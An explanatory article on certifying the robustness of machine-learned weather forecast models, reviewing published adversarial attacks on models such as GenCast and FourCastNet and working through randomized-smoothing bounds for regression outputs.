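# Certified robustness of machine-learned weather forecasts

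## What is a learned weather forecast, and what would it mean to certify one?

A machine-learned weather model is a neural network that forecasts the weather using patterns learned from decades of past data, whereas a conventional model solves the equations of atmospheric physics. Learned models became competitive within a few years. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, compared Google DeepMind's GenCast model with the physics-based forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), then the best of their kind. GenCast scored better on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time.

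In these networks, as in image classifiers, small, carefully chosen changes to the input can produce large changes in the output. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) used such changes to make GenCast forecast storms and heat waves that were not coming. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no input change within a stated set moves the forecast by more than a stated amount. Imgrund and colleagues wrote that no weather models yet had such proofs.

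### From observations to an ensemble

A forecast begins with measurements from land stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites. Satellites supply nearly 90% of the data used, according to Imgrund and colleagues. The measurements fall at irregular places and times, but a network's input must have a value at every point of a regular grid. Data assimilation produces these values by taking a short forecast from the previous cycle, known as the background, and adjusting it towards the new measurements, giving more weight to whichever source usually has the smaller errors. The result is the analysis, a gridded estimate of the present atmosphere. The standard deviation of the background's error is a convenient unit for measuring changes to the input. A change of 0.01 units is far smaller than the uncertainty already present in the background.

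The network takes the analysis as its input. GenCast takes two atmospheric states, the present one and the one from 12 hours earlier. Each state has 6 surface variables and 6 atmospheric variables at each of 13 pressure levels, or 84 numbers per grid point. The one-degree version that Imgrund and colleagues attacked has 65,160 grid points, so a single state holds over 5 million values and the pair holds over 10 million. The full-resolution version uses a quarter-degree grid with about sixteen times as many points.

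GenCast uses these two states to produce the state 12 hours ahead. It then takes its own output as the newest input, produces the next 12 hours, and continues for 30 steps, or 15 days. Meteorologists call this a rollout. *AICON* (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes the German weather service's model, which works the same way in three-hour steps, so a five-day forecast takes 40 passes. Any change in the analysis goes through the network repeatedly before it reaches the end of the forecast.

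AICON is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same field. Most deterministic models learn by minimising mean squared error. When the future is uncertain, the average of the possible outcomes gives the lowest expected error, so the models' fields tend to blur at long lead times. GenCast instead samples each next state by starting from random noise and refining it, guided by the two input states, into one sharp and plausible state. Fresh noise gives another plausible state. Price and colleagues repeated the run to get an ensemble of 50 forecasts, and the fraction of them with a cyclone over a given place serves as the probability of a cyclone there. Researchers can also get an ensemble from a deterministic model by adding noise to its internal parameters, as *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) does.

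In late 2026 several centres run learned models in daily service. ECMWF moved its single-field model, AIFS Single, and its ensemble, AIFS ENS, to version 2 on 12 May 2026, and the German service has had AICON in full operation since 2 March. In December 2025 the US agency NOAA launched a learned single forecast, a learned ensemble, and a hybrid of learned and physics-based ensembles, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). The British Met Office is more cautious. Its *Exploring future forecasting* describes physics-based models as the foundation of its forecasts and lists Google's WeatherNext 3 as being in experimental trials. AIFS also relies on a physics-based system, because it takes its input from the analysis of ECMWF's conventional system, according to ECMWF's newsletter.

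### The definition of a certificate

Let x stand for the whole input, d for a change to it, and f(x) for one number that a user reads off the forecast. A certificate for the input x, with perturbation set D and tolerance e, is a proof that

|f(x + d) − f(x)| ≤ e for every d in D.

Suppose a toy model takes only two numbers as input, and let a and b be the changes to them, in units of the background error's standard deviation. The model's forecast for tomorrow's highest temperature in a town, Easton, is 29.4 + 3a − 4b °C. Let D contain every change for which √(a² + b²) is at most 0.1. The change in D that raises the forecast most is a = 0.06 and b = −0.08, which adds 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5 °C. The opposite change lowers it most, by the same amount. So a certificate with e = 0.5 °C exists, and Easton's forecast stays between 28.9 and 29.9 °C for every change in D.

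The expression √(a² + b²) is the L2 norm of the change, and it makes D a disc. Another common choice, the L-infinity norm, limits the largest single change. If a and b can each range from −0.1 to 0.1, D is a square, and the change at its corner a = 0.1, b = −0.1 raises the forecast by 0.7 °C, to 30.1 °C. With a heat warning threshold of 30 °C, the certificate for the disc rules out a false warning, but the square contains a change that triggers one, even though the model and the limit of 0.1 are the same.

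The difference between the norms is modest with two inputs but very large with 10 million. A change of 0.01 units in each of 10 million values has an L2 norm of about 32. An L2 ball wide enough to contain that change also contains a change of 32 units to a single temperature, an error that no reasonable analysis would contain. A per-value limit excludes that error but still lets all 10 million values shift in the most harmful direction at once.

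Researchers also use sets that a single norm does not describe. Imgrund and colleagues required the changes to each variable to average zero over the grid, with a standard deviation no larger than 0.25% of the background error's. Apart from the zero average, that amounts to one L2 limit per variable. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) treats the input as a continuous curve or surface. It lets the input vary between a lower and an upper limit and also caps its slope, which excludes jagged changes. The right set depends on which input changes concern the user. A tampered satellite, an ordinary analysis error and a revised soil-moisture scheme change the input in different ways, and a proof for one may be of little use for another.

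The choice of output matters just as much, and a summary of a field can be easier to certify than the field itself. Suppose the toy model also forecasts 28 + 8a + 6b °C for a second town, Weston. Within the disc, Weston's forecast can change by up to 1.0 °C, so a certificate for the whole field, meaning both towns at once, needs e = 1.0 °C. A certificate for the regional maximum, the higher of the two forecasts, needs only e = 0.5 °C. The maximum starts at Easton's 29.4 °C and stays between 28.9 and 29.9 °C, because Weston never gets above 29.0 °C.

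For a model that samples, f(x) is a definite number only once the user picks a statistic, such as the probability of an event. Suppose the toy model adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 °C to Easton's forecast. The probability of passing 30 °C is then 27%. Changes within the disc can lower it to 14% or raise it to 46%, so the smallest possible tolerance is 19 percentage points. That might be acceptable to a power company but not to a hospital planning for a heat wave.

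### Why the tolerance is hard to choose

Most work on certificates concerns classifiers, where the question of tolerance hardly arises because an image classifier outputs a label that either stays the same or changes. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define a classifier's certificate as measuring the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. The certified radius is the largest distance for which a proof succeeds.

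A temperature has no such boundary. Predicting numbers instead of labels is called regression, and a regression model can be certified for almost any perturbation set if e is large enough. In Easton, a disc of radius 0.1 gives e = 0.5 °C, a disc of radius 1 gives 5 °C, and a disc of radius 10 gives 50 °C, which is valid but too large to be useful. Calling a regression model "certified" is therefore informative only if e is stated.

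One remedy is to use a threshold from the decision that the forecast informs as the boundary. Easton's forecast is 0.6 °C below the warning threshold and can change by up to 5 °C per unit of L2 change in the input, so the absence of a warning has a certified radius of just under 0.6 / 5 = 0.12. This works well enough for warnings, but the radius then depends on how close the forecast is to the threshold. At 29.99 °C the radius would shrink to 0.002, and the model would look fragile only because the forecast was 0.01 °C below the threshold.

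The set D can also contain only one element, no change at all. The inequality then holds trivially, so a useful proof must limit f(x) itself. Hsiang and colleagues did this for a weather model with 572.5 million parameters, proving that for one exact input its forecast temperature nowhere exceeds 47.240 °C in a rectangle around California. The proof was difficult because it covers every location in the rectangle, including those between grid points. But it is a fixed-input certificate, so it no longer applies if even one input value shifts by a thousandth of a degree. Hsiang and colleagues say they went no further because, when the input may vary, their bounds loosen exponentially with the depth of the network, and this one has eight layers. Protection against tampered or mistaken inputs requires an input-perturbation certificate, in which D contains a whole range of changes.

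### Stability, accuracy, physics and calibration

An input-perturbation certificate establishes that a forecast is stable. People easily read more into it.

If Easton reaches 34 °C, the forecast of 29.4 °C was 4.6 °C too low, even though its certificate was valid. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label for every input. It can be certified everywhere, although its output carries no information about the input. Similarly, a weather model that always outputs the long-term average for the date has a certificate with e = 0 for any D.

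Cullen and colleagues also point out that a certificate may be computed at an input that an attacker has already altered, with no sign of this in the certificate. Such a certificate can still be useful. If the attacker moved Easton's forecast to 29.9 °C with a change inside the disc, the certificate guarantees that the forecast from the unaltered input lies between 29.4 and 30.4 °C. The guarantee does not cover changes outside D.

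A stable forecast can still violate physical laws. If the toy model also predicted −2 mm of rain for every input, that prediction would be perfectly stable but impossible. In slides on its first operational AIFS model, ECMWF (2026) reported very good early performance, followed by blobs of unphysical rainfall far from any weather system. It listed among the causes a change in the initial soil moisture after an upgrade of the conventional system. Good average scores had evidently not ruled out unphysical forecasts in particular places. Developers can build the simplest laws into a model, and ECMWF now forces both of its AIFS models to respect bounds such as non-negative amounts. Subtler laws need separate tests. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* reports accuracy scores but also checks the relation between temperature and the moisture air can hold, and the balance between winds and pressure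 differences.

Hsiang and colleagues make the same separation in their proofs. For networks that imitate a known equation, they bound the residual, which is the amount by which the output fails to satisfy the equation. Where theory allows, they then convert that bound into a limit on the distance from the equation's exact solution. The second step can fail even when the first succeeds, because a small residual does not guarantee a small error. They note that neither bound is available for a purely data-driven weather model, since the method needs a known closed-form equation. Even an exact solution would be accurate only to the extent that the equation and the starting state match the real atmosphere.

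A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If it gives a 27% chance of passing 30 °C on many different days, the temperature should pass 30 °C on about 27% of them. One common test divides the spread of an ensemble by the typical error of its mean, and a ratio below 1 points to overconfidence. Price and colleagues found ratios close to 1 for GenCast, while an ensemble made by perturbing the inputs of GraphCast, an earlier deterministic model, was consistently overconfident. Such tests average over many forecasts, whereas a certificate applies to one input, so a model can have good calibration without a certificate, or a certificate without good calibration. The toy model's probability could have a valid certificate even if the model's real errors were three times as large as its noise implies. A model with excellent calibration over a year could still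 have one day on which a tiny change to the input raises the probability from 27% to 90%.

### Proofs, probable proofs and failed attacks

The certificate for Easton is deterministic because algebra proves that no change in the disc moves the forecast by more than 0.5 °C. For neural networks, the usual deterministic technique is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits layer by layer. A deterministic bound can be valid but loose. For example, someone who found the disc hard to analyse could enclose it in the square and prove a limit of 0.7 °C there, which would also hold for the disc. Cullen and colleagues add that deterministic methods constrain how the network is designed and trained, and need more computation as it grows. The proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, and Hsiang and colleagues leave the rounding errors of real hardware to future work.

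The main alternative is randomized smoothing, which replaces the original network, called the base model, with a summary of its outputs under random input noise. Mathematical theory gives a limit on how fast this summary can change as the input changes. The method works with almost any network, but nobody can compute the summary exactly for a large one. Users estimate it from a finite number of runs, so the certificate holds only with high confidence. If the outputs of 100 noisy runs have a standard deviation of 1 °C, their average has a standard error of 0.1 °C, and a user who wants 99.9% confidence must allow a margin of about 0.3 °C. The remaining 0.1% is the risk of an unlucky draw of noise, not the share of input changes that break the limit. When the draw is good, the limit holds for all of D. A centre that certified one number a day at this level should expect a bad bound at most about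 once in three years.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence than either. Suppose a tester changes the Easton model's inputs one at a time. Changing *a* alone moves the forecast by 0.3 °C and changing *b* alone moves it by 0.4 °C, so the tester reports 0.4 °C as the worst case and misses the combination that gives 0.5 °C. Serious attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest, but Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) point out in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* that a step in that direction is not guaranteed to succeed. For example, two existing attack methods failed to produce extreme wind or rain in GenCast's forecasts, but a new method by Imgrund and colleagues then did so under the same limit on the input.

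Random testing is even weaker in high dimensions. If the output depended linearly on 10 million inputs, a random change of a given L2 size would typically move it about one three-thousandth as far as the worst change of that size, because the effects of the individual input changes mostly cancel. Anderson and colleagues draw a similar distinction between methods that treat uncertainty as random and more conservative methods that guard against everything in a set. An ensemble started from randomly perturbed analyses belongs to the first group. It can be very good at showing what the weather will probably do without ever coming near the combination of small errors that an attacker would look for.

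An attack therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case, and a proof gives an upper bound. For Easton, the lower bound is 0.4 °C, the loose upper bound is 0.7 °C, and the true worst case is 0.5 °C. Attacks on GenCast have produced lower bounds, but nobody appears to have published an upper bound.

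## How much can small input changes move today's models?

The evidence comes from experiments on archived weather, not from live forecasting services. Imgrund and colleagues ran the most thorough one, an attack on GenCast. They described it in a preprint in April 2025 and presented it at a computer security conference that October.

### False storms in GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues randomly chose 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and a 2022 date for each. For each place, they looked for changes to the analysis that would raise the wind, temperature or rainfall forecast there two days later. They measured the effect on the median of a five-member ensemble so that a single outlying member could not produce it.

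The study based its cap on the changes on what one hostile satellite could do. About 100 satellites feed ECMWF's data assimilation, so an average satellite accounts for roughly 1% of the total observation error. To be cautious, the study allowed a quarter of that, 0.25%, and measured it against the background error, which is usually smaller than the observation error. The changes could cover the whole globe because a satellite in polar orbit passes over every grid point about twice a day. In the abstract, the attack is described as altering less than 0.1% of the measurements, but that figure refers to the amount of added noise. In the experiments, every value on the grid could change a little.

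The benchmark for extreme weather was based on the largest departure from the seasonal average at each location in every year on record. It was the 99th percentile of those yearly maxima, averaged over the globe. A typical place would see a departure of that size about once in a century. On average, wind and temperature forecasts reached the benchmark with about 0.08% of added noise, a third of the cap, and rainfall forecasts needed less than 0.05%. At the full cap, the forecasts rose by an average of 30.7 m/s for wind, 24.6 °C for temperature and 221 mm for rain over 12 hours. A 12-hour average wind of 30.7 m/s is comparable to the peak winds of a Category 1 hurricane. Forecasts for places near the equator were somewhat easier to attack, but even the hardest locations needed less noise than the cap to reach the benchmark.

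Imgrund and colleagues also used this method to hide three real events in the forecasts, changing the analysis two and a half days before each peak. Cyclone Amphan (2020) lost all its rain over the target region, and the forecast showed the storm weakening plausibly over the ocean on the way. The 2006 European heat wave disappeared, and GenCast instead forecast 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which any forecaster would question. Hurricane Katrina (2005) no longer made landfall near New Orleans. These are three chosen cases without a success rate, so they are weaker evidence than the results for the 100 random places.

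The results also depended heavily on the attack method. When Imgrund and colleagues removed the two main refinements from their attack and reran 200 of the targets, the average shift in rainfall fell to 18% of its original size, and the shift in wind to 56%. A tester using only the simpler method would have judged GenCast's rainfall forecasts to be about five times as stable as it would have with the full attack. Even the full attack, like any attack, gives only a lower bound on the worst-case shift.

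### Why a variance test misses the changes

Weather centres already screen observations for values that are implausible or out of line with their neighbours, but changes this small pass those checks. Imgrund and colleagues therefore tried a stronger test under ideal conditions for a hypothetical defender, where the natural errors in the analysis are random and the defender knows their exact variance. Tampering adds noise, so the defender raises an alarm if the total variance is too high. When attacks used just enough noise to reach the extreme-weather benchmark, the test detected 3.07% of attacks on wind, 2.96% on temperature and 0.20% on rainfall.

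The variances of independent errors add, so if the natural error has standard deviation b and the added noise has standard deviation s, the total variance is b² + s². With s at 0.25% of b, the variance rises by a fraction of 0.0025², or about 6 parts in a million. Even without an attack, a variance measured from 10 million values varies by about 450 parts in a million from one analysis to the next, so the rise is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

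The attacker picks the sign of every change so that millions of tiny effects on the forecast add up. For small changes, the total effect is roughly proportional to their size, so halving every change roughly halves the effect on the forecast but cuts the extra variance to a quarter. An attacker therefore gains by spreading a change thinly over many values.

The published detection rates are hard to reconcile with a cap on added noise of 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation. The test should be almost unable to detect attacks within such a cap, yet it detected 45.85% of the temperature attacks by DP-Attacker, an older method that on average reached the temperature benchmark within the cap. The rates fit better if the cap lets the total noise, natural plus added, grow by 0.25%. The added noise would then be √(1.0025² − 1), or about 7%, of the background error's standard deviation,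 28 times as much as under the first reading. That is still far smaller than the uncertainty in the background, but a certificate against this attack would have to cover a change with an L2 norm of about 230 units instead of 8 over GenCast's roughly 10 million input values.

### Attacks on FourCastNet and a regional model

In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) had the more precise goal of moving the forecast at a chosen place to a chosen value while leaving the rest of the map unchanged. They attacked two fairly small models that they had trained themselves. One was CLCRN, a graph-based network that forecast daily temperature or rainfall at 1,320 locations in North America. The other was Nvidia's FourCastNet, which they adapted to forecast one variable at a time on a coarse global grid of 2,048 points.

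For temperature, the targets lay 9 to 10 °C above or below the original forecast, about three times CLCRN's average error and five times FourCastNet's. The cap allowed any single value to change by up to 2.5 standard deviations, or about 53 °C for the global temperature data, so it barely restricted the attack. FABLE's actual changes were much smaller, averaging about 0.2 °C per value in the attack on FourCastNet. The total miss at the targeted points and times was 3.0 in standardised units. ALA, an existing method, got closer, with a miss of 0.6, but needed changes more than twice as large.

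Imgrund and colleagues easily made GenCast predict false rainfall, but not every model is so easily manipulated. Deng and colleagues tried to turn ordinary rainfall forecasts into extreme ones and the reverse. Their method, FABLE, missed its targets by as much as random noise did, and the best of the other methods came only about 9% closer.

Deng and colleagues also ran three general-purpose anomaly detectors on the FourCastNet inputs. The simplest caught 7% of FABLE's altered inputs. The most sensitive, Isolation Forest, caught 95%, but about one in three of its alarms was false. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and altered inputs, Isolation Forest must have flagged about half the clean ones. A weather centre could not use a detector with that false alarm rate, because nearly all of its inputs are clean.

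Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, attacked FourCastNet at its full quarter-degree resolution with 20 variables. They tried to make the 24-hour forecast resemble the state at hour 120. The temperature forecast came closer to that target than to the true weather, both when they could change every variable and when they changed only the temperature near the surface. Changing temperature only in a patch over South America disturbed the forecast there but did not reproduce the target pattern, possibly because the network mixes information from neighbouring regions.

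To show that the changes were small, Arif and colleagues compared their L2 norms with that of random noise of 0.3 standard deviations in all 20 variables. The temperature-only change had 0.565 times the norm of the noise, and the patch 0.105 times. These ratios make the changes look smaller than they are, because the noise is spread over 20 times as many values as the temperature-only change and about 350 times as many as the patch. Taken at face value, the ratios imply a typical change per altered value of about 0.76 standard deviations for the temperature-only attack and 0.59 for the patch, which is 16 °C and 12 °C with the global temperature spread of 21 °C in Deng and colleagues' data. Input errors that large would be obvious to a forecaster, and unsurprisingly they change the next day's forecast temperatures. *Forecasting Fails* is therefore much weaker evidence of fragility than the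 GenCast study.

### Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack

According to Arif and colleagues, FourCastNet's developers added random noise of 0.3 standard deviations to the starting state and found that the ensemble mean stayed close to the undisturbed forecast. This suggests that the model tolerates ordinary, unstructured errors. But an ensemble mean hides some of the changes in individual members, and the noise was not chosen to change the forecast.

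Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) made the fairest comparison between random and chosen changes in *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?*. They moved the input values of an already trained FourCastNet up or down by 0.05, or roughly 5%, picking the signs at random in one run and to increase the forecast error in the other. The random signs did no visible harm, while the chosen signs produced false wind patterns and a larger error. Because the changes were the same size in both runs, only their signs can explain the difference. In the same study, an image classifier was right 89% of the time both without noise and with random noise, but only 18% of the time with chosen changes of equal size.

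In experiments on temperature, Deng and colleagues also found that random input changes steered the forecast toward a target less accurately than FABLE's changes did. They generated many random changes to FourCastNet's input and kept the one whose forecast came closest to the target. Its average change per value was about 20 times as large as FABLE's, yet its forecast missed the target by 12 times as much.

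Random changes do so little because their effects mostly cancel across millions of inputs, and running more trials barely increases the largest effect found. In a linear model with 10 million inputs, a random change has less than a one in 10²⁰⁰ chance of having even 1% of the effect of the worst change of the same size.

Changes chosen by an attacker lose most of their advantage over random ones when a model has very few inputs. Zhang and colleagues also tested a physics model whose only input was a temperature. A temperature can only go up or down, so a random change goes in the same direction as the attacker's half the time. At some temperatures random noise did more harm than the attack, because the attack used the direction that looked worst for a tiny change, which was not the worst direction for a larger one.

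### What an attacker would need

All these attacks used the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to find the most harmful changes. Imgrund and colleagues consider this realistic because many leading models are public, and Deng and colleagues list GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet, Microsoft's Aurora and IBM and NASA's Prithvi-WxC among them. An attacker without the weights would have to learn from the model's responses. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that 1,000 trials, a low number for such an attack, would take 500 days on a system that makes one forecast every 12 hours. An attacker could instead train an imitation of the model on its published forecasts, but that would also be slow.

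Timing is another obstacle. The attacker has to plan the changes before the analysis exists, using a forecast of it, whereas the algorithm that Imgrund and colleagues describe uses the real analysis. Centres also issue new forecasts every few hours, so the tampering must continue until someone acts on a false forecast. Imgrund and colleagues think this could help the attacker, because data assimilation carries earlier tampering forward, but they did not test it. They also did not test whether an attacker who controls only some observations could produce the required changes in the analysis.

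The real atmosphere also magnifies some small differences, so a large response is not always a fault in the model. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses GenCast to look for physically plausible changes to the atmosphere that would alter the rainfall forecast, and contrasts them with adversarial changes "that exploit model artifacts". Imgrund and colleagues did not separate these two kinds of change. They limited the average and spread of their changes but did not require the altered winds, pressures and temperatures to be physically consistent with each other. They suggest that checking for such inconsistencies might expose an attack, although real analyses contain some too.

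None of these studies attacked AIFS or AICON, the models that ECMWF and the German weather service run every day. They may be more or less stable than GenCast. Weather centres are at least aware of the subject, since ECMWF's *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (2025), an EU-funded report, is partly about it.

Imgrund and colleagues argued that centres should delay large-scale deployment unless they can fully trust their data sources, because detection fails and certifiably robust weather models are not yet available. That condition is hard to meet for a system that depends on satellites from many countries. The case for delay is strongest where a forecast would trigger costly action with no second opinion. It is weaker where forecasters still compare the forecast with one from a physics-based model, although the comparison does not show which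 is wrong when the two conflict. The centres did not delay, and the German weather service put AICON into full operation less than five months after the conference.

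## How does adding noise to the input certify a regression model?

Randomized smoothing replaces a network's single output with a summary of its outputs under random input noise. If an attacker shifts the input, the noisy inputs shift with it. As long as the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new distributions of noisy inputs overlap heavily, so the summary can change only a little.

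### The bound for a yes/no event

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible version of this argument for image classifiers. The argument is based on a bound for a single yes/no event, such as "the forecast is below 30 °C".

Let the noise in each input value be independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, and let p be the probability of the event when the network runs on x plus noise. Someone then shifts x by a change d with L2 norm r. The new probability of the event is at least

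Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ(1.28) is 0.9, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. An event with p = 0.9 keeps a probability of at least 0.78 after a shift of s/2 and at least 0.5 after a shift of 1.28s.

To see where the bound comes from, think of the event as the set of noisy inputs for which the answer is yes. The user knows that this set has probability p but does not know its shape, so the proof has to allow for the shape that loses the most probability when the noise shifts. Let t be the distance of a noisy input from x, measured in the direction of d. The shift changes the likelihood of that noisy input by the factor

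exp(rt/s² − r²/2s²),

which depends only on t and increases with it. The set that loses the most therefore consists of the noisy inputs with the smallest t, up to whatever cut-off gives the set a probability of p. Such a set is a half-space: everything on one side of a flat boundary, in this case one at right angles to d. Before the shift, t has mean 0 and standard deviation s, so the cut-off is sΦ⁻¹(p). After the shift, t has mean r, and the probability of falling below the same cut-off is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s). A half-space on the opposite side gives the matching upper limit, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/s).

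A smoothed classifier returns the label that the base model gives most often under noise. If that label has probability p, it keeps its majority for every shift smaller than sΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone is not enough to certify any larger set that contains the ball of this radius. Normally distributed noise therefore naturally gives certificates in the L2 norm.

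The toy model's forecast for Easton was 29.4 + 3a − 4b °C. With s = 0.1, its noisy forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and 88% of them are below the warning threshold of 30 °C. The certified radius for "no warning" is 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12, the same as the radius found by algebra. The two agree because the model is linear, so the noisy inputs with forecasts below 30 °C form a half-space. In a real network that set usually has another shape, and the true radius is then larger than the certified one.

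In practice users work with a lower confidence limit for p, and large radii require many runs. Even if every run gives the same label, certifying a radius of 4s with 99.9% confidence takes roughly 100,000 runs, according to Cohen and colleagues. They used that many runs for each photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection, and each photograph took 110 seconds.

The base model also has to work well on noisy inputs. Images with heavy noise in every pixel are unlike anything in a clean training set, so Cohen and colleagues added noise during training. For a radius of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, their best model was correct and certified on 49% of the test images, and correct on 67% without an attack. For a radius of 3, the best model needed more noise, and the figures fell to 12% and 44%. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) treats the need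 for noise training as one of the method's main limitations. The theorem covers any model, but in practice developers usually have to retrain the model with noise, which takes computing time and somewhat reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

### Why an average needs a further assumption

The mean of the noisy outputs is the obvious summary for a model that outputs numbers. If the outputs always lie between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, the yes/no bound still holds with (g − l)/(u − l) in place of p, where g is the mean output. Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020) point out in *Detection as Regression* that the resulting bounds are often very loose. Suppose Easton's forecasts could range from −90 to 60 °C, slightly beyond the extremes measured at the Earth's surface. With s = 0.1 and shifts of up to 0.1, the bound places the mean forecast between −25 and 55 °C, although its true range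 is 28.9 to 29.9 °C. The bound is this loose because it uses only the mean and the two limits, so it has to allow for a model whose noisy forecasts are all either −90 or 60 °C.

Without limits on the model's output, the change in the mean forecast has no bound. Suppose the noise reaches a remote half-space of inputs once in a million runs, and the model's forecast there is a million degrees too high. This adds 1 °C to the mean. After a shift of s towards the half-space, the noise reaches it about 87 times in a million runs, and the mean rises by another 86 °C. An error of a billion degrees would make the rise a thousand times as large, so no finite tolerance covers every possible model. Testing would probably not reveal the problem, because 10,000 runs would miss the half-space 99% of the time.

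### Trapping the median between two percentiles

Chiang and colleagues avoided the difficulty by using the median. Their proof applies the yes/no bound to the event "the output is at most y". Let y be the level that a fraction Φ(r/s) of the noisy outputs do not exceed at the original input. After a shift of size r, the fraction at or below y is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(Φ(r/s)) − r/s) = Φ(0) = 1/2,

so the new median cannot be above y. The same argument from the other side gives a lower limit. For every shift of size up to r, the median therefore stays between two percentiles of the outputs at the original input, Φ(−r/s) and Φ(r/s). For a shift of s/2 these are the 31st and 69th percentiles, for a shift of s the 16th and 84th, and for a shift of 2s roughly the 2nd and 98th.

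The outputs do not need to be bounded, because an extreme value that occurs once in a million runs barely moves any of these percentiles. For Easton with s = 0.1, the 16th and 84th percentiles are 28.9 and 29.9 °C, exactly the range that algebra gave for the disc of radius 0.1.

The limits are close together when the noisy outputs are similar. Suppose that 80% of the noisy runs for a town forecast 3 mm of rain and the other 20% forecast 40 mm. The median is 3 mm, and the upper limit for a shift of s/2 is also 3 mm. For a shift of s, the upper limit is 40 mm, because the 84th percentile falls among the 40 mm runs. The limit jumps from 3 mm to 40 mm at a shift of 0.84s.

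Chiang and colleagues sorted the outputs and used the binomial distribution to choose the ranks that bound the percentiles with a given confidence. These bounds are valid for any number of runs. For a shift of s, the highest of 40 outputs is above the 84th percentile with 99.9% confidence. A shift of 3s involves a more extreme percentile, and the same confidence requires about 5,100 runs.

A model with many outputs can use the same runs for all of them. For the limits to hold for all the outputs at once, the user divides the permitted risk of a wrong limit among the outputs. With 1,000 outputs, keeping the total risk at 0.1% raises the number of runs needed from 40 to 80.

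### Certificates for a range of acceptable outputs

Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, begin with a range of outputs that the user would accept, such as anything within 1 °C of a given value. Let p be the probability that a noisy run at the original input gives an acceptable output, and let P be the lowest probability that the user will tolerate. The yes/no bound then gives a certified radius of

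s(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

If p is 0.99 and P is 0.9, the radius is 1.04s. For every change to the input within that radius, at least 90% of noisy runs still give an acceptable output, but the remaining runs could give any output. When there are several outputs, the method takes the smallest of their radii, and the probability P applies to each output separately. A model with 1,000 outputs and P = 0.9 could therefore satisfy the certificate with about 100 outputs out of range in a typical run.

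Rekavandi and colleagues also certified the mean of many runs, for models with bounded outputs. A follow-up, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024), notes that when those bounds are loose, averaging can give a smaller radius than leaving the model unsmoothed. It replaces the mean with a trimmed mean, which drops a fraction α of the outputs at each end and averages the rest. This is the ordinary mean when α = 0 and the median when α is close to one half.

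Trimming keeps a few bad outputs from making the average unacceptable. If at most αn of the n outputs are outside the acceptable range, all the outputs left after trimming are within it, and so is their average. Suppose each of 50 runs has a 90% chance of an acceptable output. Without trimming, and with no limit on how bad an output can be, the mean is sure to be acceptable only if all 50 outputs are, and the probability of that is 0.5%. With 20% trimmed from each end, the average has at least a 99% chance of being acceptable. So if p is 0.99 at the original input, it is still at least 0.9 after any shift of up to 1.04s, and the trimmed mean of 50 runs has at least a 99% chance of being acceptable.

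In both papers, the acceptable range surrounds the base model's output for the original input. Zhang and Frank (2026) argue in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* that the range should instead surround the smoothed model's output, because that is what the user publishes. The difference matters when noise shifts the outputs systematically. For example, the base model might forecast 29.4 °C for the original input, while its forecasts for noisy inputs cluster tightly around 27 °C. The smoothed forecast is then very stable, but the method certifies nothing because hardly any noisy forecasts fall within 1 °C of 29.4 °C.

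The yes/no bound holds for any range fixed in advance, so a user could centre the range on the smoothed output by estimating that centre from one batch of runs and the probability p from a second. Cohen and colleagues do much the same for classifiers, with a small first batch to pick the label and a larger one to estimate its probability. Zhang and Frank's claim that recentring the range would invalidate the guarantees therefore seems too strong.

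### Using the variance and the gradient

Zhang and Frank certify the ordinary mean, and they use the variance of the outputs under noise, C, instead of fixed limits. For a tolerance e, their certified radius is

r = s·√(log(1 + e²/C)),

where log is the natural logarithm. They derive it with the calculus of variations, but there is a shorter route. Let w be the factor by which the shift changes the likelihood of a noisy input, which is the same exponential as in the yes/no case. The change in the mean output equals the average of (f − g)(w − 1) over the original noise, where f is the output of a noisy run and g is the original mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average cannot exceed the product of two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the output is √C, and that of w is √(exp(r²/s²) − 1). Setting the product equal to e and solving for r gives the formula.

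Suppose a temperature forecast has a standard deviation of 1.5 K under noise, and the user can tolerate a change of 3 K. Then e²/C = 9/2.25 = 4, and the certified radius is s√ln(1 + 4) = 1.27s. If the noisy forecasts were normally distributed, the certified radius for the median would be 2s for the same tolerance, because 3 K is two standard deviations. The variance formula gives a smaller radius because it holds for outputs with any distribution, including those of a model whose output grows exponentially in the direction of the shift.

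Information about the gradient rules out some of those models. Let G be the length of the smoothed model's gradient at x, which is the fastest rate at which its output changes per unit of input. The largest possible change in the mean is then

rG + √(C − s²G²) · √(exp(r²/s²) − 1 − r²/s²).

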